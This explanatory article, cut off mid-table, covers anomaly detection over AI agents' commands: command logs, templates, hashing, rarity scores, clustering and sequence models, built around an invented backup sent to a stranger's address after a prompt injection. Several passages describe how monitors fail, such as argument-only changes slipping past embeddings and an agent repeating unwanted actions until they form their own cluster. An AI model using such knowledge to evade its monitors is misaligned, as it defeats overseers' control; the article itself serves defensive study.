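# Scoring AI Agents' Commands Against Their Past Behaviour

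## What it means to judge an agent's commands by its past

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the model proposes the next action based on the result. Programmers use agents to test code, edit files and deploy programs, and companies use them to answer customers and query databases. Most of these actions are routine, but a small number can wipe a production database or send private data to a stranger, and few people have time to read every action to find them. One way to monitor an agent is to learn what its approved actions usually look like and flag new actions that do not fit. Security researchers call this technique anomaly detection, and they have applied it to human users and ordinary programs for nearly forty years.

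### The loop and its log

An agent's model produces text, some of which requests a command. The command is either a line for the operating system's shell, such as `npm test` to run a project's tests, or a call to a software tool such as a file editor. The surrounding software reads the request, checks whether it is allowed, executes it, and adds the result to the text that the model receives on its next turn. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a command. *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) follows this cycle through the log of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The software logs the user's prompt, the request to the model, the reply, the decision on the command, the command's result, and then the next request to the model. Every event carries the session's identifier, so an analyst can put the commands of one session back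 in order. A trace is this ordered record of commands, with their arguments and results.

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can produce a similar record. According to Anthropic, the software creates an entry for each user prompt, files the model requests and commands that followed under it, and gives each command one sub-entry for the time it waited for permission and another for its execution. This tracing is off by default, and when an organisation turns it on, the software still redacts prompts, arguments and contents until somebody enables each of them. With those redactions, a log can show that an agent ran forty shell commands but not where the fortieth sent its output. Even with everything enabled, the trace omits the output of any call that ends in an error. Anyone who wants to build a baseline, a statistical description of an agent's past approved commands,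 has to choose these settings first, because nobody can recover the missing arguments afterwards.

### How approvals enter the record

A command can be approved or rejected after an agent proposes it and before it runs, and at first the user usually made that decision. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command like `npm test` in Claude Code's Manual mode brings up a prompt with the command and a short description. The user can approve the command, reject it, or approve it and skip future prompts for commands that begin the same way. Some prompts also offer a switch to an automatic mode. A built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls` and `grep`, normally runs without a prompt.

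If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the software saves a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that code repository. The equivalent permission for file edits expires when the session ends. The rule saved for a shell command can differ from what the user saw. If someone approves `git status && npm test`, which is two commands on one line, the software saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` needed no permission.

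"Approved" can mean several things in a log. Claude Code logs each decision as an accept or a reject, together with its source. Anthropic lists the possible sources: the configuration, a hook (a script that runs before the command and can decide on it), a permanent or temporary choice by the user, or the user's refusal. The entry for a command's result has the same two fields. An analyst can use them to separate commands that a person looked at at the time from those that passed under a standing permission. Even a person's approval may be weak evidence, though. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

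### An invented agent with 10,000 approved commands

In an invented example, a company has one software agent working on its product and a log of 10,000 approved commands.

| Kind of command | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test and build runs | 5,000 | 50% |
| Version-control commands (saving and sharing changes to the code) | 3,000 | 30% |
| File reads and edits | 1,800 | 18% |
| Deployments to staging, a copy of the live system for trials | 190 | 1.9% |
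| Database backups to company storage | 10 | 0.1% |

The agent now proposes an eleventh backup, to an address that appears nowhere in the log. The company may have opened a new storage account last week, or the address may be the server of an attacker who planted an instruction in a web page the agent read. The text of the command could be identical in both cases.

### Rules, baselines and second models

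Fixed rules would settle the matter by that text. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then the rules that require a prompt, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. The software enforces the result whatever instructions the model has received. Rules need no history, and anyone can work out beforehand what they will do, but whoever writes them must have thought of the case. If the company's rule allows all backups, the backup to the new address goes ahead. If the rule allows only backups to company storage, it stops the command, at least when the rule's writer has foreseen the various ways of writing that command. These are easy to miss. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

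Comparing a command with a baseline doesn't require a list of dangerous commands, but it does require a detailed record of enough approved commands, with few harmful ones among them. For the backup, the software would find ten earlier backups, all sent to company storage, and give the new command a high anomaly score. This score measures how poorly a command fits the baseline and doesn't indicate who owns the address.

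The remaining option is a second model that reads the command and judges what it would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that does this as a classifier. Actions that match fixed allow rules and file edits inside the project skip the classifier, which judges everything else before it runs. A quick yes-or-no pass clears most commands, and only those it flags get a second pass with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might sway the classifier toward approval, and tool outputs, because they can contain hostile instructions.

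This approach needs no history of the agent, but it does need preparation. Someone has to list the domains, storage accounts and services that count as the company's own, because by default the classifier trusts only the repository in which the agent is working. It also needs block rules, of which Anthropic supplies more than twenty, exceptions to those rules, and the user's own words as evidence of what they authorised. If the new address is on the company's list and the user clearly asked for the backup, the classifier would probably allow the command. If either is missing, it should block the command. Anthropic has since met the same difficulty with code, where a push to a repository can be routine or a leak depending on the destination. The classifier now checks whether that destination is public, private or trusted, as Anthropic reported when it announced that auto mode would become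 the default on several plans from 14 August 2026.

A company can combine these methods. Claude Code already runs rules ahead of its classifier, and an anomaly score could be a filter that takes little compute and runs before a second model, or another input to that model.

### From user profiles to agents

The division between rules and baselines is old. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes misuse detection, which looks for known patterns of attack, from anomaly detection, which assumes that the form of the attack is unknown and looks for departures from normal behaviour. Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model had already given anomaly detection its general form. A system built on her model keeps a historical profile for each user, compares each new audit record with the appropriate profile, updates the profile when necessary,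 and reports anything that does not fit.

Other researchers then built profiles from the shell commands that people typed, and this work is the most similar to command monitoring for agents. Profiles were attractive because a rule has very little to match when an intruder uses a stolen account. Powell (2021) points out in *Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning* that the login is valid and the software is authorised. The methods in Powell's survey of this literature range from rules about which command follows which to hidden Markov models, which explain a sequence of commands by unobserved states that the user moves through. The more elaborate methods were not clearly better, and one analysis that Powell cites found hidden Markov models inferior to simpler methods based on frequency.

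Forrest and colleagues studied a program's behaviour instead of a person's. They recorded the system calls of `sendmail`, a mail server. A system call is a request that a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. For each call, they stored in a database which calls followed it one place later, two places later, and so on. In their worked example, they looked three places ahead in a normal run of eight calls, which gave 18 pairs to check. When they replaced one call with another, four of the 18 pairs were not in the database, a mismatch of 22%.

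The full `sendmail` database came from 112 test messages and more than 1.5 million system calls, but had only about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. At a sequence length of six, successful attacks on `sendmail` produced mismatches of 0.3% to 4.2%, while normal mail produced none. The zero for normal mail is weak evidence about false alarms, because the team had kept adding mismatches from normal messages to the database until none remained, and had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use.

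Commercial products later applied the same idea to employees' accounts, and then to devices, servers and applications. The research firm Gartner named this wider field user and entity behaviour analytics in 2015.

Agents don't closely resemble either programs or employees. Forrest and colleagues expected stable patterns because a program's code is mostly static and its system calls sit at fixed places in that code. They chose to study privileged system programs rather than users partly because such programs do a limited range of things. An agent works at a program's speed, but its range of tasks is closer to a person's, and it may run different commands for the same request on different days. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Exabeam, argues that an agent may legitimately work at three in the morning,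 when activity on an employee's account would raise suspicion, and may call on dozens of services within seconds. The piece offers no measurements and Exabeam has an interest in the subject, but it seems right that the hour and volume of activity, two easy signals for a human account, mean much less for an agent.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends choosing separate measurements for each agent, such as commit rates and commands executed for a coding agent or outbound email for a customer support agent. Agents are easier to watch than employees in one respect, because each command they request passes through a single program that can log it beside the user's request and can also hold it back.

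### Five steps, before or after the fact

Judging commands against a baseline takes five steps.

1. Record: the software logs each command with its arguments, its result and the decision on it.
2. Represent: it converts each command into a form that allows comparison, for example by putting a placeholder where a file name stood.
3. Group: it gathers similar past commands, or similar sequences of them, into patterns, each of which it treats as one routine.
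4. Score: it computes how poorly a new command fits those patterns, and may combine that anomaly score with the harm the command could do to obtain a risk score.
5. Act: if the score exceeds a threshold, the software flags the command, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it.

An error early in this chain is hard to repair later. If the representation drops the destination address, the eleventh backup becomes identical to the other ten, and no scoring formula can separate them. Forrest and colleagues kept the names of system calls but ignored the arguments, so a database like theirs would probably show nothing odd about the new backup.

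They also analysed their traces offline and only reported the mismatches, without setting a threshold or acting on them. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) described pH, a system that monitors every running process and delays or aborts anomalous system calls as they happen, aiming to stop an intrusion before it compromises the machine.

An agent's commands can likewise be checked before each one runs or audited after the session. Only the check beforehand can stop the backup from leaving the company, but it has to rely on the command and the trace so far, since there is no result yet, and the agent must wait for it to finish. An audit comes after the data has gone, but the auditor has the whole trace and as much time as the case deserves. The auditor may notice that the agent read an unfamiliar web page, then listed the databases, then made the backup,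 a sequence more telling than any single step.

AWS recommends a middle course, in which a severe enough anomaly in a measurement that has left its expected band triggers automated steps. These save a snapshot of the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations, revoke its credentials, and alert the workflows that depend on it. The goal is to isolate the agent within minutes of detection, whereas AWS says manual quarantine can leave an affected agent running for hours. But an agent can send a small database across a network in seconds, so a command that nobody can undo needs to be checked before it runs. The audit is still useful in such cases, because whatever it finds can be removed from the baseline before the software compares the next session's commands with it.

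## When two commands count as the same

A new command can look unusual only in ways that the baseline records. If the software stores every command as "ran a program", running tests and deleting a database count as the same event, whereas two routine test runs may count as different events if it stores every character. Whoever builds the baseline has to choose a level of detail between these extremes, and can choose different levels for different parts of a command.

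The company's backups show why this choice matters. Suppose an invented program, `backup-db`, made the ten earlier backups and sent each to `store.company.example` in a file named after the date. The eleventh backup goes to `files.example.net` instead.

| Level of detail | An earlier backup | The eleventh backup |
|---|---|---|
| Category of operation | copy data | copy data |
| Program and subcommand | `backup-db create` | `backup-db create` |
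| Template without the destination | `backup-db create {database} --to {address}` | `backup-db create {database} --to {address}` |
| Template with the host | `backup-db create {database} --to store.company.example/{file}` | `backup-db create {database} --to files.example.net/{file}` |
| Full text | `backup-db create orders --to store.company.example/2026-10-05.dump` | `backup-db create orders --to files.example.net/2026-10-06.dump` |

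The two backups look the same at the first three levels. They differ at the last level, but so do the ten earlier backups, because their dates differ, and tomorrow's routine backup will look just as new. Only the template that keeps the host and drops the date isolates the change that matters, which is the different host.

### Categories, programs and subcommands

Coarse categories can still be useful. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, a study of intruders who use another person's account, sorted Unix commands and Windows applications into a taxonomy and modelled how people search a computer. It reports that this method caught every intruder and flagged 1.4% of harmless cases. An intruder on an unfamiliar machine probably has to look around more than its owner does. A coding agent routinely searches files, so the search category would reveal much less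 about it.

Much of the early research on human users recorded only program names. Maxion and Townsend (2002) used command lines without arguments so that they could compare their results with those of Schonlau and colleagues, who had tried several methods on such data. Of these, the method with the fewest false alarms caught 39.4% of intruders at a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. *Masquerade Detection Using Enriched Command Lines* (2003) calls the results from such data a moderate success. The search study had the same false-alarm rate but used its own data, so the comparison doesn't prove that categories work better than names.

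Two commands can run the same program and do very different things. For example, `nc`, which opens network connections, can test whether another machine answers or give that machine control of a shell, depending on the options used. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists such a pair among the harmless and harmful commands that a loose detection rule fails to distinguish.

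Adding the subcommand, or the program that a command launches, removes some of this confusion. For example, `sudo` runs another program with administrator rights. grith's *Command structure analysis* documents a tool that scores commands before they run. The tool allows `sudo apt-get update`, which refreshes a list of software packages, but holds `sudo bash`, which opens a shell. It skips options when it looks for the launched program, so `sudo -u deploy bash` still counts as opening a shell. The tool uses fixed rules with scores that people chose, but a baseline can divide commands in the same way.

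### From raw commands to templates

A template is a command with placeholders in its variable parts. Take six harmless lines from the company's agent:

1. `npm test -- tests/login.test.js`
2. `npm test -- tests/cart.test.js`
3. `git commit -m "Fix header"`
4. `git -C web commit -m "Add logo"`
5. `cd web && npm run build`
6. `backup-db create orders --to store.company.example/2026-10-05.dump`

The software first splits any line that contains several commands, so line 5 becomes `cd web` and `npm run build`. Dense shell syntax can be hard to split. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks agents' shell commands before execution, could not parse 11% of 65 dangerous bash test commands, for example because they nested one command deep inside another. Ordinary commands should be easier to parse, but the software needs a way to handle those it can't, such as sending them to a person.

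Next, the software separates the program, the subcommand, the options and the arguments. In line 4, `-C web` only sets the folder git works in, so the software can move it to a separate field. The rest of the command then has the same form as line 3. This step also handles `git -C . push`, which the text-based rule against `git push` missed.

Finally, the software replaces values that vary with placeholders for their type.

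| Template | Lines |
|---|---|
| `npm test -- {file}` | 1 and 2 |
| `git commit -m {text}` | 3 and 4 |
| `cd {folder}` | 5 |
| `npm run build` | 5 |
| `backup-db create {database} --to {address}` | 6 |

The six lines contain seven commands, which reduce to five templates. The template keeps `build` because `npm run deploy` would start a different script. Shell grammar doesn't distinguish words to keep, such as `build`, from values to replace, such as `web`, so the software needs information about each program.

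Programs that turn system logs into templates make both kinds of mistake. According to *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021), they sometimes treat a variable value as fixed text, which turns one kind of event into many. They also sometimes discard a word that matters. For example, a normal message containing "machine check enable" received the same template as a fault message containing "machine check interrupt". On one dataset, the widely used program Drain assigned 899 messages to templates that covered both normal and abnormal states.

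*Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) isolates the second mistake by keeping the log messages unchanged and merging their templates until a normal and an abnormal sequence become indistinguishable. The template `backup-db create {database} --to {address}` makes the two backups indistinguishable in the same way.

The company could keep the host in the template, as in the fourth row of the first table. It could also use the coarse template and store the values that each placeholder has taken. The eleventh backup would then have a familiar template and an unfamiliar address. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) does something similar for sensitive arguments. It allows doubtful actions whose values have appeared before and come from trusted sources, and passes the rest to a language model to judge. Someone still has to decide which arguments are sensitive,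 and the obvious candidates are those that determine who receives data or what the command deletes.

Sometimes the command doesn't include the important value. `git push` sends code to whatever address is in the repository's settings, and `./deploy.sh` can have its destination written inside the script. To compare destinations, the software has to look them up before the command runs and store them with the template.

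### Full text and embeddings

Keeping every argument avoids these decisions but makes a large share of ordinary work look new. If a third of the company's 3,000 version-control commands are commits with unique messages, 1,000 of its 10,000 approved commands match no earlier command. File edits add more, since each contains the text the agent wrote.

Some attacks can be detected with much less detail. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared learned detectors with a simple list of the program names and paths seen in training. Across four datasets of recorded computer activity, the list matched or beat the selected detectors on the main measures at a fixed threshold. Names and paths can be enough when an attack runs an unfamiliar program, but they would miss the eleventh backup because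 it uses the same program as the other ten.

The software can also measure how similar two texts are instead of checking whether they match. *Carbon Filter* (2024), a system for sorting security alerts, computes a similarity digest of each command line. Similar texts get similar digests, whereas an ordinary hash, a short code computed from a text, changes completely when one character changes. Two backup commands with different dates would therefore have similar digests. The digest it uses needs at least 50 bytes of text, so the system first had to lengthen the command lines in about 2% of the alerts. An agent that often runs `npm test` would probably produce a larger share of short commands.

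A text embedding can capture the similarity between two commands even when their templates differ. It is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings or uses have similar lists. For example, an embedding can place `npm test` near `npm run test`, which does the same thing. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) describes cmd2vec, a method that learns embeddings for the pieces of command lines from a large collection of command lines. It also includes the command line of the parent process, the program that started the command.

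However, commands with similar embeddings can have very different consequences. The two backup commands share almost all of their text, so their embeddings may be close even though one sends data to a stranger. Embeddings also don't always improve on simpler methods. Momeni and colleagues at Google found that simple models based on short runs of text could classify command lines as well as models based on embeddings. Their running example was a classifier for one known type of attack, in which a machine gives an outsider control of a shell, and a few telltale fragments of text may be enough to detect it.

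### A command and its neighbours

All of these forms can describe a sequence of commands as well as a single command. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes a common procedure in which the software divides a log into sessions or time windows, encodes each sequence as templates, embeddings or raw text, and computes a score. In *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (2024), a classifier for single lines mainly caught commands that open a shell to an outsider, while a version that read several lines together could detect attacks spread over a series of suspicious steps.

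*SENTINEL* (2026) analyses sequences of up to five Windows commands run within an hour. It turns each command into 768 numbers, then weighs each command against the others using a calculation called attention. Its training data included 892 harmless sequences and 355 malicious ones. Five commands may cover a fair part of what an administrator does in an hour, but an agent can run five in a few seconds. A web page the agent read twenty commands earlier would fall outside the sequence.

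Longer sequences bring back the problem of novelty. Even the five templates above can form 3,125 different sequences of five commands, and most would not appear in a short history.

Agent-Sentry uses more selective context. For each argument, it records whether the value came from the user's request or from an earlier tool call, and whether that tool reads trusted data. An address that the user typed then counts as different from the same address copied from a web page. Sequeira and Iqbal report that their full system blocked 94.3% of successful injections (hostile instructions hidden in data that the agent reads) and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on two benchmarks. The full system includes a language model that judges doubtful cases, so those figures don't measure the value of this context alone. The agent itself reports where its arguments came from, and the researchers don't fully trust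 those reports.

### What names and contents reveal

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared a coarse and a detailed representation using the same model. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. Its 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones use 34 tools in total. In 81.9% of the attacks, the attacker changed both the arguments of tool calls and the responses. Another 11.1% changed only responses, and 7.2% changed only arguments.

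Zavrak also used ATBench, which has 502 harmless sessions, 497 attacked sessions and 2,084 tools. A third collection combined the first two with 832 harmless sessions from another source.

The detector represents each session as a graph. Each tool call is a node, and a link joins it to the next call. A link also joins two calls when text from the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. If an agent reads a file and then emails part of its contents, the graph can connect those two calls even when other calls come between them.

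Each node in the coarse version held the tool's name, the length of the response and a number computed from a hash of the arguments. Zavrak calls these features metadata. Each node in the detailed version held one embedding of the arguments and one of the response. GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, then combined each node's numbers with those of its neighbours and classified the whole session.

AUROC measures the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On RAS-Eval, the model reached 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. The attacks mostly changed what the calls contained rather than which tools were called, so the metadata contained little evidence of them.

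The graph contributed less than the embeddings. A neural network that ignored the links reached 0.896. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 using only the averages and maximums of the embeddings in each session, and a random forest, another tree method, reached 0.974. On ATBench, where sessions were shorter and attacks subtler, the best result was 0.784. The score on the combined collection was 0.986, but Zavrak warns that the model may have learned to recognise where a session came from, since one source supplied only harmless sessions.

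Dividing the data differently can change the result almost as much as changing the features. In a separate comparison with another graph network, GAT, the metadata result was 0.898 when Zavrak split the sessions at random into training and test sets. It fell to 0.640 when the two sets shared no tasks.

A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test data. If a calendar task appears in the training data 45 times under attack and five times without one, a model can learn that the task's mix of tools usually means "attacked" and apply that guess to the calendar sessions in the test, without learning anything about attacks. A task-disjoint split keeps all of a task's sessions in one set, so memorising tasks doesn't help. Zavrak assigned 70% of the tasks to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing. The score for content features also fell under this split, but only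 from 0.992 to 0.891.

The size of the correction depends on the tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar check on AgentDrift, a benchmark whose tasks share one set of tools within each domain. A simple model that counted tool calls scored 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. Unfamiliar tools had a larger effect than unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers hid all the tool names during testing, a model that read the sequence of tools fell from 0.936 to 0.674. Another that used only general features, such as the number of calls and the length of responses, stayed at 0.830. A baseline built on tool names could therefore lose much of its value when a company gives its agent new tools.

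Rich content has a different weakness, which is that a classifier can learn quirks of how the data was generated. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but only 0.520 when Abbasi and colleagues applied it to another benchmark, AgentDojo. Part of the reason was that the word "2026" appeared in about 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training sessions and fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Zavrak acknowledges a similar risk in RAS-Eval, where eight language models produced the harmless sessions but all the attacks targeted one. The embeddings may have captured some of that model's writing style.

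Zavrak's detector audits finished sessions, including the responses, so in this form it couldn't check a command before it runs. In one test run, it caught 36.8% of the attacks that changed only the arguments. The classifiers also learned from sessions labelled as harmless or attacked, and even the version that began with only harmless sessions needed labels in a second stage. The results therefore test which features carry information about attacks, but they don't show that a baseline of approved actions alone would find the same attacks. A company usually has few or no examples of attacks on its own agent to learn from.

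### Twins that differ only in their destination

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, describe a case in which no model can make up for a missing detail. They wanted to find AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. Their software detects agents and doesn't judge whether an agent's commands are harmful, but their argument about representation applies to commands too.

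An observer can see two kinds of information about a program, its behaviour and its identity. Behaviour includes the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity includes the names of the software and of the remote service. Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave the same but have different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour has to give both the same answer. If only one is an agent, the detector either misses it or raises a false alarm on the other.

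To test this, Canale and Soulis ran 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, five times each on one computer. In one pair of twins, the same Python script kept the same shell open and connected at the same intervals, but one copy contacted Anthropic's model service and the other an index of Python software. A rule that matched a script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell flagged nine of the 12 agents. It also flagged four of the nine harmless workloads (all three twins and an ordinary software installation). A broader rule flagged ten agents and the same four harmless workloads.

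The researchers' own detector combined behaviour with the identity of the remote service. In most of the runs as an ordinary user, it found all 12 agents and flagged none of the harmless workloads. However, the researchers had corrected the software after some of these cases failed, and it found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. The two rules' failure on the twins is more convincing, because it follows from the information they lacked. The researchers acknowledge that timing or traffic volume might still separate real agents from real automation, because few pairs outside a test are exact twins.

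The two backup commands look the same once the template drops the address. Restoring the address distinguishes them but doesn't show who owns the new address. Canale and Soulis's detector had the same limit and missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the software's catalogue.

### The privacy cost of arguments

A baseline that stores full arguments exposes whatever people and agents put in them, including customers' names, private file names and passwords, to anyone who can read it. Leaving the arguments out may make detection much worse. Zavrak notes that the metadata version, which had an AUROC of 0.64, may be the only option where privacy rules restrict the inspection of content.

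NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation of a monitor for agents, describes a profile that stores a hash of each file path the agent has used. The same path always gives the same hash, so the monitor can tell whether a path is new without keeping its name. It rates the severity of a new path by category, with credential files rated high and ordinary documents low. Its alerts contain a label such as `SENSITIVE_CREDENTIALS` instead of the path. The documentation says the profile doesn't store raw network domains either, but it describes hashing only for paths.

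Hashes only show whether two values are identical. The hashes of `report-may.pdf` and `report-june.pdf` are as different as those of two unrelated files, so nobody can later turn them into a template, and the company has to separate the parts of an argument before hashing them. If it hashes `store.company.example` alone, tomorrow's routine backup matches the earlier ones and the backup to `files.example.net` doesn't. Hashing the whole address with the date would make every backup look new. An analyst who receives the alert also needs another source for the real address, because the hash doesn't reveal it.

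An ordinary hash doesn't hide a value that someone can guess, because a person with a list of likely file paths can hash each one and look for matches in the baseline. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Category labels reveal less than hashes, but they erase every difference within a category, so an agent that switches from one customer's documents to another's appears to do nothing new.

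Records with the arguments removed still show when the agent worked. Canale and Soulis keep no content and only the host of certain web addresses, but they note that hourly records of an active tool form a timeline of when its user works with an agent. A company therefore has to decide how long to keep even these reduced records and who may search them.

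## Grouping routine commands and scoring the outliers

Once commands are in a comparable form, the software can count them, measure the distance between them, track their order, or learn rules for which tool leads to which. Each approach produces its own anomaly score, and the eleventh backup stands out much more in some than in others.

### Counting how often a command occurs

The simplest score depends only on how common a kind of command is in the baseline. If a kind has probability *p*, its score is −log2 *p* bits. A kind that makes up half of all commands scores 1 bit, one that makes up a quarter scores 2, and each further halving adds another bit.

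A kind that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. To avoid this, the software adds one to every count, which statisticians call add-one or Laplace smoothing. With *N* commands in the log and *K* kinds, a kind that occurred *c* times has

score = −log2((*c* + 1) / (*N* + *K*))

The company's log has 10,000 commands of five kinds. Backups to a new address form a sixth kind with a count of zero, so the denominator is 10,006.

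| Kind of command | Count | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Test and build runs | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| Version-control commands | 3,000 | 1.7 |
| File reads and edits | 1,800 | 2.5 |
| Deployments to staging | 190 | 5.7 |
| Backups to company storage | 10 | 9.8 |
| Backup to a new address | 0 | 13.3 |

A threshold of 12 bits would let the usual backups through and stop the new one, if the template keeps the host. It would also stop every other new command. The agent's first use of a harmless code formatter scores 13.3 bits, and so does its first attempt to delete a database. The score for a new command also rises with the size of the log, reaching 16.6 bits after 100,000 commands, at which point a score of 13.3 bits would no longer indicate a new command.

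Counting cannot detect a harmful command of a common type. A file edit that adds a back door to the product scores 2.5 bits, like any other file edit.

Vinay and Mangal (2024), in *SCADE*, describe a more detailed version that Microsoft runs on command lines in its data centres. It targets attackers who misuse legitimate tools that are already on the machine. SCADE combines the command line with details such as the user and the parent process, splits this record into pieces, and gives each piece a rarity weight:

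weight = log((*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) + 1)

*N* is the number of records and *n* is the number that contain the piece. If the company applied this formula with base-2 logarithms to its log, including the eleventh backup, `npm` would weigh about 1.0 (assuming all test and build runs use it), the usual storage host 9.9, and the new host 12.7. These weights are close to the scores in the table, but nobody had to define a category for backups to new addresses. SCADE adjusts each weight for repetition within the record and for the record's length, then adds up the results. It also scores pairs of pieces this way, because a familiar user and a familiar machine may never have appeared together.

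When a record scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the recent average, SCADE checks it against local history. Vinay and Mangal include this check because a rare command can be harmless, such as a test command an administrator runs once a year. For each flagged command, the software collects five days of figures, such as how often the command ran on that machine and how many commands that user ran. An isolation forest then scores these figures. This method repeatedly divides the data at random points and treats a case as unusual if it takes few divisions to separate it from the rest.

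The local check should help with a command that is rare across the company but routine on one machine. It is less clear how the check would help with the yearly test, since five days of history would almost never include the previous run.

The evidence for SCADE is thin. In a trial on real data-centre activity, it found the commands of a red team (staff who act as attackers) with what the paper calls a signal-to-noise ratio of 100%. The paper doesn't report how many attacks there were or how many harmless commands the software flagged. SCADE also found two certificate-related processes that someone had started for testing and left running for more than a year. They weren't attacks, but finding them was probably useful to the company.

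### Measuring the distance to past commands

Counting treats two kinds of command as either the same or different, while a distance can also show that they are nearly the same. Suppose distances in the company's log run from 0 to 1, any two of the ten old backups are 0.1 apart, and every other kind of command is 0.8 from them. The new backup is 0.3 from each old one because only its host is unfamiliar.

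K-means is the best-known way to group commands by distance. An analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the software places *k* centres among the commands. It assigns each command to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its commands, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The anomaly score of a new command is its distance from the nearest centre.

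K-means works poorly for a log in which one routine has 5,000 commands and another, such as backups, has ten. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025), a study of intrusion-detection datasets, criticises k-means for assuming convex groups of similar size, when the categories in such data differ greatly in size. With only a few centres, the ten backup commands have almost no effect on the centres' positions. The software would probably assign them to a larger group and score them as far from its centre.

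Density clustering doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and according to *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (2026), it can find groups of any shape. The most common version, DBSCAN, has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A command is a core point if at least that many points lie within the radius around it. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, as does any other command within the radius of a core point. *Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data* (2025) applies the method to borehole measurements and treats every point outside the clusters as an anomaly.

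The two settings decide what happens to the backups.

| Radius | Minimum points | Ten old backups | New backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | Form a cluster | Outside |
| 0.2 | 20 | Outside | Outside |
| 0.4 | 5 | Form a cluster | Joins their cluster |

Only the first row gives the company what it wants. In the second, ten approved backups count as anomalies because each command needs twenty neighbours and the routine has only ten examples. Other rare but legitimate routines, such as a quarterly certificate renewal or a yearly test of the backups, also end up outside every cluster, because the method defines a routine by how many examples it has. The third row is more tolerant, which avoids this problem but means it accepts the stranger's address along with the company's.

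Without examples of attacks, the company has little basis for choosing between these rows, and the best setting can vary widely. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares the actions of one group of AI agents with those of other groups to find distinctive behaviour. The researchers used HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN whose main setting is the minimum cluster size, as a baseline. The best size was 128 on one testbed, 256 on another and 2 on the third. The researchers found these values using the correct answers, which a company monitoring its own agent doesn't have.

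DBSCAN labels each command as "inside" or "outside" a cluster, but a monitor usually needs a number. *FARM* (2026), a system for classifying malware, computes a centre and a distance threshold for each DBSCAN cluster. It then measures how far a new sample lies from each centre and treats the sample as an outlier if every distance exceeds that cluster's threshold. *Hodoscope*'s comparison used HDBSCAN to estimate how strongly a new action belongs to an existing cluster, and treated weak membership as unusual.

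Nearest-neighbour scoring does not use clusters. The software finds the *k* approved commands closest to the command being scored and averages their distances from it. With *k* = 5, an old backup scores 0.1 and the suspicious new one scores 0.3. With *k* = 20, an old backup has only nine similar neighbours and the other eleven are 0.8 away, so it scores 0.49, while the new one scores 0.55. The rare routine then looks almost as strange as the suspicious command, much as it did under clustering with a minimum of twenty points.

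A serious change to a command may move its embedding only a short distance, as with the two backups. Zavrak says his detector missed most argument-only attacks because swapping one file path for another moves the embedding so little that the result may fall within normal variation. An agent can also repeat an unwanted action so often that those actions form a dense cluster of their own and no longer stand out as outliers. *Hodoscope* therefore builds its clusters from the actions of every group except the one under suspicion. A company with one agent could do something similar by comparing this week's commands only with clusters from earlier weeks.

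### Following the order of commands

An agent that edits a file, runs the tests, commits the change and deploys it is doing routine work. If it deploys straight after the edit and tests afterwards, it has still run the same four commands, so a score based on counting them is the same. A first-order Markov chain can distinguish the two sequences because it is a table of probabilities for the next command, given only the current one.

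The software builds one by counting how often each kind of command followed each other kind. The counts below are invented but fit the company's log, and for simplicity they assume that every command is followed by another.

| Current command | Next: test | Next: version control | Next: file | Next: deployment | Next: backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1,790 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 10 | 0 | 5,000 |
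| Version control | 1,700 | 810 | 320 | 170 | 0 | 3,000 |
| File | 1,350 | 170 | 270 | 8 | 2 | 1,800 |
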